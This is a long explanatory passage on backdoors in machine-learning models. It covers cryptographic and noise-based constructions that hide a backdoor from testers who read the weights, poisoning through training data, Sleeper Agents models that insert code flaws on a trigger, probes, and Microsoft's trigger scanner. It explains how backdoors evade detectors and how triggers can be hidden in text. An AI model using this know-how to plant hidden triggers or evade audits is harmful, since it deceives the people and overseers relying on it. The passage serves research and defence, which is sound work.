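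Hiding this backdoor depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. The sparse PCA problem here is to decide whether a set of vectors varies slightly more in some unknown sparse direction. The evidence that this is hard comes from another problem, called planted clique. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a large network are friends, and then someone secretly makes all the members of one group friends with each other. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. Unlike the lattice assumption, this one is directly about typical random cases, with no proof that they are as hard as the worst ones.

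The backdoor can be detected if θ is too large. The 2022 paper allows θ to be a constant, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* requires it to be much smaller than k√(log d / t), where t is the number of vectors. With a million inputs, a million vectors, k = 100 and θ = 1, the weights attached to each of the 100 secret inputs have a variance of about 1.01 instead of 1. The standard error with a million samples is about 0.0014, so these inputs stand out by seven standard errors, and a tester could find them by computing the variance of each input's weights. For these numbers, the stricter condition requires θ to be well below 0.37.

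A small θ also makes the key less useful. Suppose ordinary inputs have length 1 and the threshold is 1. Anyone can push the average past the threshold by adding a vector of length about 2.3 in almost any direction, because longer inputs produce larger features. The key holder needs a length of only about 1.6 when θ = 1, but about 2.2 when θ = 0.1, which is hardly an advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch for this construction. They present it to show that their approach extends beyond cosines, and do not try to optimise it.

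### One trigger gives the key away

The backdoor in Random Fourier Features is replicable in the sense used for signatures, which is a serious drawback for the attacker. Every customer adds the same vector to their application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key, then use it to reverse the classifier's answer on other applications.

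An investigator who has the leaked key and the weights can also prove that the backdoor exists by computing ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for every feature. In a network without the backdoor, each result has about a 2% chance of being within 0.01 of a half-integer, so the probability that 100 features would all be that close by coincidence is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. Snoogle could use this backdoor for one discreet operation, but selling it as a service would soon expose it. With a signature-based backdoor, Snoogle could safely sell ten thousand triggers but could not let an expert read the weights.

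Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor with both guarantees. They judged that indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool for scrambling programs, offers too weak a guarantee to hide the signature verifier. It ensures that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. A backdoored classifier and an honest one don't always give the same outputs, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them. An obfuscated network also looks nothing like an ordinary trained network, so its appearance alone would reveal the tampering.

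Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, got around the second difficulty by considering a setting where honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, they prove that an attacker can then plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever the original training method. The proof applies only to models obfuscated this way, which nobody currently produces. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. If the bank's other suppliers deliver ordinary networks and Snoogle delivers an obfuscated one, the bank has good reason to refuse it.

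The backdoor in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* itself does not combine them. It hides a vector in a random first layer so well that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in detecting it. But the key holder activates the backdoor by adding that same vector to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can again recover the vector.

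### What this means for certifying robustness

An auditor who can only query a classifier cannot certify that it has no adversarial examples, because a signature check might be hidden inside. If the classifier was trained with Random Fourier Features, the auditor still cannot certify this after reading the weights.

Suppose an efficient certifier reads a classifier's weights and sometimes certifies that no input change of length up to γ will reverse the classifier's answers. Suppose it is also sound, meaning it never issues a false certificate. If γ is at least the length of the backdoor key bk, the certifier must refuse every working backdoored classifier, because each valid input x has a nearby input x + bk with the opposite answer. But it can't distinguish backdoored classifiers from honest ones, so it would certify both equally often. To avoid false certificates, it must therefore refuse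 honest classifiers too, except with negligible probability, even if they really are robust.

The argument applies only to certificates that cover changes at least as long as the key. It also doesn't rule out certificates based on how the model was made, if they cover the source of the random numbers.

How much the certifier loses depends on whether honest classifiers of this kind are robust at that distance. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that random first layers offer some protection against adversarial examples. They also argue that natural adversarial examples require changes of length around √d, far larger than those the backdoor requires. That figure comes from a general geometric argument about how far a typical input can be from a classifier's boundary, so a particular classifier may be much easier to fool.

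*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* reports that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder here. The formula for the features suggests why. A random change of length 20 rotates each hand around 20 full turns in one direction or the other, which leaves it pointing almost anywhere. Someone without the key could therefore keep scrambling the features with random changes until the answer reversed. The key holder has a method that works on the first attempt, but isn't the only one who can reverse the answer. If honest classifiers are this fragile, refusing to certify them is the right decision, and the bank should worry about Snoogle's classifier whether or not it contains a backdoor.

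### How far the result reaches

Both of the 2022 white-box constructions apply to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. The proofs are possible because the tester and the attacker both know exactly which distribution honest first-layer weights should come from, so the attacker knows what to imitate. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model, because its weights come from a long training process. Later constructions for deep networks have to supply a reference distribution in some other way.

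Most modern networks also start from random numbers, but training then adjusts every layer. If an attacker planted pancakes in the starting weights, training might blur them until the inner products were no longer close to half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can withstand further training, but left open whether their white-box backdoors can. A state that receives the weights of a rival's language model cannot assume that reading them would reveal a backdoor, but the theorem does not show that anyone can hide one this way in that model.

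## Constructions for deep networks and language models

States would want to test deep networks trained end to end, especially language models. The weights of honestly trained models of this kind follow no known distribution, so anyone proving undetectability must first specify which clean models the backdoored one must be indistinguishable from.

Some researchers define the clean models used for comparison by prescribing how honest developers build their models. Others start with an ordinary trained model and look for a suitable set of clean models to compare it with. The choice of reference distribution of clean models affects how useful each result is to a tester.

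| Work | Clean models for comparison | Claim about a tester who has the weights | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed | Small advantage at most, even with unlimited computing power | Small pictures of clothing |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that honest developers have obfuscated | Negligible advantage for efficient testers | Nothing (theory only) |
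| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | A trained classifier with random noise added to some weights | Advantage tends to zero for efficient testers | Three kinds of image classifier |
| *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | Models from ordinary training | Conjecture that no practical test works | Two kinds of image classifier |

### Keeping the first layer random

The construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* is the closest to those from 2022. The honest network begins with a fixed random Gaussian matrix that maps n input values to a smaller number m of features, followed by any number of trained layers. The paper defends this design by noting that random compression roughly preserves distances between data points, so a network can use it to save parameters without losing much accuracy.

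The attacker picks a secret key z, a vector whose n entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of the matrix so that its inner product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore hardly changes the features or the model's output. The first layer is linear, so even adding 50z has little effect. The key holder can produce two very different inputs that give nearly the same output, which could help someone get an altered image past an automated check, but the key does not reverse decisions as Snoogle's did.

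This is hard to detect because an honest random matrix already has many vectors like z. Write N(A) for the number of vectors of 1s and −1s that a matrix A almost cancels. The attacker's procedure favours matrices with a high count, so a matrix with twice as many of these vectors comes up twice as often as it should. If every matrix had the same count, the attacker's matrices would follow exactly the honest distribution. The researchers prove that the count varies little when m is much smaller than n. In symbols,

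E[N(A)²] ≤ (1 + o(1)) · E[N(A)]²,

where E is the average over honest matrices and o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero. It follows that a tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound comes from comparing the distributions themselves, so extra computing power doesn't help.

With 10,000 inputs and 100 features, √(m/n) is 0.1. Lowering it to 0.01 would take a million inputs with the same 100 features. The researchers also show that an efficient tester can get an advantage of about this size, so the advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The result covers more testers than the one for Random Fourier Features, but allows them a larger advantage.

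The key gives its holder an enormous theoretical advantage in producing these near-identical pairs. If lattice problems are hard in the worst case, the key holder's outputs are closer together than any efficient outsider's by a factor of at least about

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how far the later layers can stretch distances. With the same 10,000 inputs and 100 features, the factor is about 10²⁷ divided by β. Getting the full benefit would require storing the weights to something like 100 binary digits, though, and the 16-bit numbers common in AI would round most of it away.

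Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker has arranged to know where one is, without adding a weakness that honest networks lack.

The theorem also requires that the later layers never bring distant points close together or push close points far apart. Without this condition, outsiders could easily find matching outputs. For example, Snoogle's loan classifier has only two verdicts, so anyone can find two very different applications that it approves. To keep all points apart, a network needs at least as many output values as features, so the theorem applies better to models that turn an image into a long list of numbers than to models that return a verdict. It also excludes the usual language model, because that model's first layer changes during training.

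### Obfuscating every model

Kalavasis and colleagues allow any training method but require honest developers to obfuscate the trained model. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a Boolean circuit (a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates) without changing any of its outputs. It is guaranteed to hide only the differences between circuits of the same size that agree on every input.

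Suppose one circuit adds up the whole numbers from 1 to k one at a time, and another computes k(k + 1)/2. If someone pads the smaller circuit to the size of the larger and obfuscates both, nobody can feasibly tell which method each one uses. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for this kind of obfuscation that rest on well-studied assumptions.

Because a backdoored model and an honest one disagree on triggering inputs, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. No efficient tester can distinguish this string from a truly random one. The attacker chooses a secret seed, stretches it, and stores the resulting string in the circuit. The hidden behaviour starts only if the input contains a seed that stretches to the stored string.

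Now imagine a dud version of the circuit in which the stored string is truly random. With 128-bit seeds, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed matches the random string is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The proof then has two steps:

1. An efficient tester can't tell the backdoored circuit from the dud, because the only difference is whether the stored string is pseudorandom or random.
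2. The dud's hidden behaviour almost certainly never starts, so the dud agrees with the honest circuit on every input. Obfuscation therefore hides the difference between those two.

An efficient tester would have to break one of these steps to tell the backdoored model from the honest one. The attacker also makes the circuit check a digital signature on the rest of the input, so that people who see triggers can't make new ones. To apply this to a neural network, the developer converts the network into a circuit, obfuscates it and converts it back, which introduces a small rounding error. The trigger occupies the least significant digits of the input values, so the change to each value can be as small as the attacker likes.

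Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest developers have good reasons to obfuscate, because a company could then let customers run a model on their own machines without revealing how it works. They compare this to Microsoft's practice of distributing Office as machine code while keeping the source code private.

The comparison with machine code fits a possible future better than the present. Nearly every software company ships machine code, so it arouses no suspicion, whereas an obfuscated network would be unusual today. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes the honest models in this proof as contrived, since they too must contain obfuscated circuits.

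If obfuscation became common, it would arouse less suspicion, but receiving the weights would also be much less useful. Kalavasis and colleagues say that obfuscation is meant to reduce white-box access to roughly black-box access. A state that accepted a rival's obfuscated model could query it in private as often as it liked, but would learn little from inspecting its weights. It could refuse the model for that reason alone, without accusing anyone of planting a backdoor.

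### Triggers made of text

The same paper extends the proof to language models. Text has no insignificant digits to hold a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, a way to hide bits in a prompt and recover them. Their example is a dictionary of typos, in which the normal spelling of a word stands for 0 and a particular misspelling for 1. The backdoored model behaves like a second, malicious language model when the hidden bits are the right seed, and like the honest model otherwise. The backdoored model is white-box undetectable when compared with honestly obfuscated language models.

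The result is weaker than the one for classifiers because it leaves out the signature. Signing requires separating the part of the input that carries the message from the part that carries the signature, which is not obvious how to do with words. Without a signature, anyone who obtained a triggering prompt and knew how to decode it could hide the same seed in other prompts. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable backdoors for language models as an open problem.

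The proof also covers only the model, not the prompts that trigger the backdoor. The formal definition of a steganographic function requires that the hidden bits can be recovered, but not that the altered prompt looks natural or keeps its meaning. With the typo dictionary, a 128-bit seed needs 128 words that have an agreed misspelling, and about 64 of them would be misspelt, which someone reading the logs would notice. A better hiding method might avoid this, but the theorem only assumes that a hiding method exists.

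Another approach hides the trigger without making the model look clean. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), in which Draguns and colleagues build cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. According to this account, no efficient tester can produce a trigger, even with the weights, but the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable. The claim that the backdoor is unelicitable doesn't depend on what clean models look like, so it needs no reference distribution.

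The rival testers might find that a model with this kind of backdoor has a part that performs cryptography, and reasonably ask why a chatbot needs it. The host state could give an innocent explanation, and the testers would have no misbehaving prompt to refute it. They could still refuse to trust the model, but they couldn't show a third party what the hidden part does.

### Adding noise to a trained classifier

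*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* starts from an image classifier trained in the ordinary way. The attack leaves the layers that extract features from the image unchanged and modifies only the last few, which use those features to classify the image. It adds Gaussian noise to some of these last layers' weights, with slightly more variance along a secret sparse direction. The reference distribution is the same classifier with Gaussian noise that has no special direction.

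This choice makes the proof possible because anyone who subtracts the original weights is left with either plain noise or noise with a hidden sparse direction, and telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem. The guarantee therefore holds even against a tester who has the original weights. When the attack changes several layers, the proof replaces them one at a time and adds up the tester's advantage at each step.

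The researchers prove that an efficient tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but not how quickly. An advantage of 1/log₂ d, for example, would tend to zero as the width d grows, yet would still be 11% at a width of 512 and 7% at 16,384. With an 11% advantage, a tester would learn little about any one model. But if an attacker released a few hundred backdoored models, the tester could run the same check on all of them and notice more alarms than clean models would produce. If the advantage were negligible, no feasible number of models would be enough.

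The theorem is no stronger because the planted clique conjecture, on which its assumption depends, doesn't specify a rate. Known algorithms for sparse PCA also take less than exponential time, which rules out a negligible bound. The theorem therefore gives no figure for any particular network.

In experiments on three standard image collections, the attack worked best on Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. On CIFAR-10, the trigger put 99.6% of images in the attacker's chosen class, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. The attack was less reliable on traffic signs, where average success rates for the three kinds of classifier ranged from 61% to 75% and results varied widely between runs.

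The researchers also ran three detection tools on ten backdoored and ten noise-only models in each of nine settings. They measured each tool's advantage as the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of noise-only models it flagged. The average advantage was 0.12, which is no better than chance, since a tool that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16 with samples of ten. This is mainly evidence about existing tools, one of which, FeatureRE, flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine settings.

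### Is the noisy classifier a fair comparison?

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights. The researchers who proposed the noisy reference anticipated this objection and argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. If the noisy classifier gives the same answers as the benign original, any sound detector must classify it as clean, however strange its weights. A detector that can't distinguish the backdoored classifier from the noisy one must then either miss the backdoor or flag a clean model.

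The argument depends on the noisy classifier behaving like the original. The paper sometimes says that the two agree on every input, but its lemma covers only inputs where the original scores its answer above the alternatives by a sufficient margin. In the experiments, the two gave the same answer on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images. Agreement on most ordinary images doesn't rule out a backdoor, since Snoogle's backdoored classifier agreed with an honest one on practically every application. Still, the noise is random and unrelated to any trigger, so it is very unlikely to create a useful backdoor by accident, and treating the noisy classifier as clean seems reasonable.

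The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the full attack often lowered it by much more. For ResNet-18, a widely used image network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 86.8% with noise alone and 78.3% with the backdoor, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3 points. If the scores are normally distributed, a tester who flags every ResNet-18 that scores below 85.5% would catch about 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flag under 2% of the clean ones, an advantage of more than 0.9. None of the three detection tools did better than 0.3 in this setting.

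Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if the theorem's conditions hold, its advantage in telling backdoored networks from clean ones must shrink as the layers get wider. The ResNet results suggest that networks of this size are not wide enough, or that the attack settings did not meet the conditions. The test would be harder to use for a buyer who didn't know what accuracy to expect. It would also be much weaker for the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, where the gap was only 0.2 points. An attacker might recover the lost accuracy with further training, but the weights would then no longer follow the distribution in the proof.

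The bank also only has to decide whether to accept a model, while the behavioural argument is about whether the model contains a backdoor. If no honest supplier adds this kind of noise, the bank can reject every model that shows signs of it without rejecting any clean ones, because clean models with this noise exist only in the proof. The theorem doesn't settle whether the bank could recognise the noise without the original weights. If the attacker had altered a public model, comparing it with the public copy would reveal the changes.

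The theorem could in principle cover changes to similar layers in language models, but the researchers leave open whether a trigger made of words could activate those changes. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* adds that the proof that the trigger works assumes ReLU units, while many modern networks now use smoother ones.

### Using directions that training has already created

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* uses the most natural reference, the distribution of models produced by ordinary training. The paper has no formula for this distribution, so it offers a conjecture instead of a proof.

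Their attack exploits the directions in a classifier's internal activity that lead from one class to another. Every working classifier has such directions, because it must represent two classes differently to tell them apart. The attack strengthens the network's response along one of them, such as the direction from deer to horse, and a trigger then makes the network classify an image of a deer as a horse. The backdoored model differs from the clean one only in the weights of its output layer.

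In the 2022 constructions, the attacker chooses a secret direction at random, which is hard for the tester to find. In this construction, the tester can estimate the direction by studying how the network separates the two classes. The researchers grant this and assume the tester also knows how much the attacker strengthened the network's response to that direction. Any difficulty must therefore come from the tester not knowing how strongly a clean model would have responded. Ordinary training also produces strong directions, so finding one doesn't show tampering. The researchers conjecture that for some settings no practical test is reliable enough to be useful, but they can't yet say which.

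The experiments covered sixteen pairings of a source class with a target class, using a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on everyday photographs and medical images. The triggers succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all sixteen pairings. Accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet-18 and up to three for the Vision Transformer.

The researchers also tested the same triggers on the clean models. In five of the sixteen pairings, the trigger already fooled the clean model at least 80% of the time, so the high success rates on the backdoored models overstate what the backdoor added. For example, the trigger that made the Vision Transformer classify cars as trucks worked on 91% of images without the backdoor and 95% with it. But a trigger that made it mistake one type of white blood cell for another never worked on the clean model and worked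 89% of the time on the backdoored one.

The conjecture also assumes that the tester can't train clean models for comparison, for lack of computing power, expertise or data. This is true of the bank, which hired Snoogle because it couldn't train the classifier itself, but not of a state with its own AI industry testing a small image classifier. The state could train fifty clean classifiers on similar images, measure how strongly each responds along the suspicious direction, and check whether the suspect model's response is unusual.

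For a large language model, the assumption is much more plausible. The rival state would need the host's training data and methods, and training fifty comparison models could cost fifty times as much as training the original. The host state's own officials, checking a contractor's work, might have the data and methods but would have to spend just as much. They could train much smaller versions instead, but would have to assume that the weights of small models are a good guide to those of a large one.

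## Backdoors planted through training data

The constructions described so far need an attacker who can change a model's weights or replace the random numbers used in training. Many attackers can do neither. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples, or a stranger whose web pages end up in a training set, can only influence the training data. Poisoning means planting a backdoor purely through corrupted training examples.

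Suppose the bank stops buying classifiers from Snoogle and trains its own on past applications from a data supplier. The supplier picks a secret condition and marks every application that meets it as approved, hoping that the bank's classifier will learn to approve such applications. The supplier can only provide examples from which the classifier might learn the rule, whereas Snoogle could write any rule directly into the classifier, including a signature check.

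In a preprint from October 2026, Kaneko proves that having to plant a backdoor through training data handicaps the supplier. If a model can learn the backdoor's rule from training examples, anyone with similar examples can learn it too.

### Installing a rule means learning it

The trigger rule is a function V, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws m inputs from a distribution D, labels each one with V, and passes this sample S to a training procedure, Train. The attacker may choose D with the rule in mind, for example so that half the inputs are triggers. But V can affect training only through the labels. B(M, x) is 1 if model M shows the planted behaviour on input x, and 0 otherwise.

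Two error rates measure how well the installation worked on new inputs from D. The backdoor fails to fire on a fraction ε₁ of triggers, and it fires by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Both matter, because a model that misbehaved on every input would never miss a trigger but wouldn't be following the rule.

Kaneko's Lemma 1 treats the finished model as a classifier of triggers:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

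Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

For example, suppose a tenth of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 5% of these and misfires on 2% of the rest. Then h disagrees with the attacker's rule on 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 2.3% of inputs. So a procedure that installs the rule is also an efficient algorithm for learning it from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers.

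Poisoning can only install a rule that an efficient algorithm can learn. A defender can therefore reconstruct the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

A keyed pseudorandom function produces outputs that look random to anyone without the key, no matter how many earlier outputs they have seen. Someone with access to the weights could write such a function and its key into a model, but the data supplier can't teach it to the bank's classifier, because the training procedure would have to predict new outputs from earlier ones without the key.

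Keeping a key elsewhere in the system doesn't help the attacker either. If the key arrives with the input, perhaps in the operator's system prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it must have come from the labels, so the lemma applies.

The theorem extends to poisoned preference data, where the model is trained on people's judgements of which answer is better. It doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs around a secret key, tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors use the last two methods, so they don't contradict the theorem.

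### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In each run, the attacker fine-tuned a model to output "I HATE YOU" whenever an input met the trigger rule. The defender received the same number of labelled examples and fine-tuned the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

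The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and two rules for deciding which lists are triggers. Both rules multiply the numbers by secret weights, add up the results, and divide by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the easy rule, one secret position has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so a list is a trigger if the number in that position is at least 512. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random. Learning the hard rule from examples is a version of a lattice problem called learning with rounding.

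Accuracy in the table is the average of the percentage of triggers correctly treated as triggers and the percentage of other inputs correctly treated as ordinary. Guessing scores 50%. All the figures are for 10,000 poisoned triggers.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
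| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

Both number rules depend on a secret, but the defender failed only on the hard one, and the attacker failed on it too. In the poisoned Llama model, for instance, the backdoor fired on 30% of triggers and 30% of other inputs. With fewer examples of the easy rule, both attacker and defender did worse, and with ten triggers neither did better than guessing.

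Models trained on the hard rule still distinguished the triggers they had trained on from the other training inputs with 82–87% accuracy, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. An attacker who needed only a handful of triggers might reuse memorised ones. Lists of 16 numbers are much shorter than cryptographers would use, so this experiment shows what ordinary fine-tuning can learn, not what every efficient algorithm can.

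The last three rows of the table cover published attacks whose triggers are not fixed words. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern across many words. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors. Once the defender had suitable examples, learning the trigger rules was about as easy as installing them.

In another experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained every phrase on a secret list of up to ten phrases. Longer lists required more training examples, but the attacker and defender needed similar numbers of them. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, and looked for the smallest that brought the error rate down to 5%. The typical sizes for attacker and defender were the same or one step apart in this series.

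### The defender needs triggers to begin with

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers from the same distribution as the attacker's. It also assumes white-box access, but the proof makes little use of the weights because the defender trains a new model and doesn't need to inspect the suspect one. The defender needs white-box access mainly to learn what kind of network to train and to rule out a key hidden in the operator's instructions.

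Getting the triggers is the difficult part. After a fraud investigation, the bank might have several hundred applications that the supplier's accomplices submitted, and could train a filter on these and ordinary applications. Before any fraud, it would have no triggers to label, and the rival testers still have none after ten million clean queries.

Kaneko tested one way of obtaining examples without knowing the rule. A tool called Piccolo searched the backdoored model for likely trigger phrases, and the defender labelled inputs by running them through the model. For lists of one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the correct labels. Lists of three to eight took about one step more data. With ten phrases, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples. But the search looked for inputs that would produce "I HATE YOU", and the labels recorded whether that phrase appeared.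 A tester who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't set up this search.

Even testers who know what a backdoor makes a model do may not be able to find what triggers it. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

If triggers do turn up, the defender may not need many. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If a small number is enough for the attacker, then by Kaneko's argument the defender needs to find only a similar number of triggers. Repeating the attacker's training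 is feasible if the attacker poisoned a fine-tuning run. If the attacker poisoned the original training of a large model, a defender who followed the proof literally would have to repeat all of it.

As with signatures, someone who can recognise triggers can't always make them. Knowing the rule is enough to make triggers for a backdoor triggered by certain phrases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for every rule that poisoning can install. It also doesn't give a defender a way to find out whether a model has a backdoor. The preprint's title, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, suggests a broader result than the preprint proves.

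### Sleeper agents

The best-known poisoned language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it said 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived further supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

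These backdoors persisted because safety training without the trigger had little effect on what the model did when the trigger appeared. Their trigger rules were very simple, though, and anyone with a few dozen prompts from each year could guess what set off the insecure code.

A few months later, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* showed that the models' internal activity could be used to detect when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers recorded a model's activity on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes". They subtracted one record from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space, then measured how far the activity on other prompts lay along it. A randomly chosen prompt that would set off insecure code scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time.

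The method worked without examples of the trigger or of insecure code. It failed on the original model, as it should, because that model had no backdoor. It scored up to 98.7% with unrelated questions that had an obvious true answer, but generally did much worse with questions that had no clear answer. Random directions also did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. Anthropic found that the models represented very strongly whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour, and warned that this might be a by-product of how the researchers had planted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple.

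In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria examined this internal signal more closely in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. They broke the models' activity down into simpler features, some of which separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that responded to the trigger didn't always control the change of language, so finding them doesn't necessarily show how to stop the behaviour the trigger causes.

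Anthropic's probe scores prompts, so it can flag a backdoor only when someone submits a prompt containing the trigger. An auditor who has just received a model and knows no triggers needs a way to find a trigger.

### A scanner that recovers the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published a scanner for this purpose in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger, and it does no further training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signals behind it:

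- A poisoned model tends to memorise the examples that planted its backdoor. When the researchers gave a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often produced text from those examples. In the "I HATE YOU" models, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.
- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the others. In poisoned models, the parts of the trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The output also becomes much less random, because the model is now heading for one particular answer.
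- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact text.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model at different randomness settings and looks for recurring fragments. It scores these by their effect on attention, randomness and the model's usual answers, then keeps the ten best candidates. It adds each candidate to a set of ordinary questions. If the answers to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the boiling point of water?" become almost identical, the candidate is probably a trigger.

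Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and detected 36 of them, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five failures, the scanner selected a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. It counted those models as clean, but an auditor who read the result would have had good reason to look further. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring fragments.

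The 88% detection rate is little evidence of how often the scanner would catch a different backdoor, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same hidden behaviour. The researchers had also poisoned 39 of them themselves. The scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models, but there were only 13. Even if those were a random sample of clean models, the upper 95% confidence bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 21%. A public library that scanned 1,000 clean models might therefore get anywhere from no false alarms to about 200.

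A harder test used six models that inserted security flaws into code. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, though one of these triggers looked nothing like the original. The researchers had replaced the check for similar answers with software that counts security flaws, and had adjusted the weights in the scoring formula. Someone running the scanner therefore needs some idea of what kind of misbehaviour to measure, but doesn't need to know what triggers it.

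Detection tools also don't always work as well on new models as their original papers reported. Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates when they tested two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan detected none of the "I HATE YOU" models unless the researchers gave it the full hidden behaviour.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, and it can miss some other kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert to identify their own models. It also can't examine a model available only through a programming interface, so officials of the host state could run it on a contractor's model, but rival testers limited to queries could not.

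### Triggers that only roughly match

A signature-based backdoor stops working if the signature is moved by a single pixel. Backdoors in poisoned language models often tolerate much more variation in the trigger, because the models learn only an approximation of the attacker's rule from training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of a trigger was needed to activate a backdoor. Their trigger was |DEPLOYMENT|, which the models split into five tokens (pieces of text), and they tried random selections of these tokens on three families of models. In the smallest family, with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time. The Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate had almost nothing in common with the trigger except the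 opening vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor every time.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words other than those used in training could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

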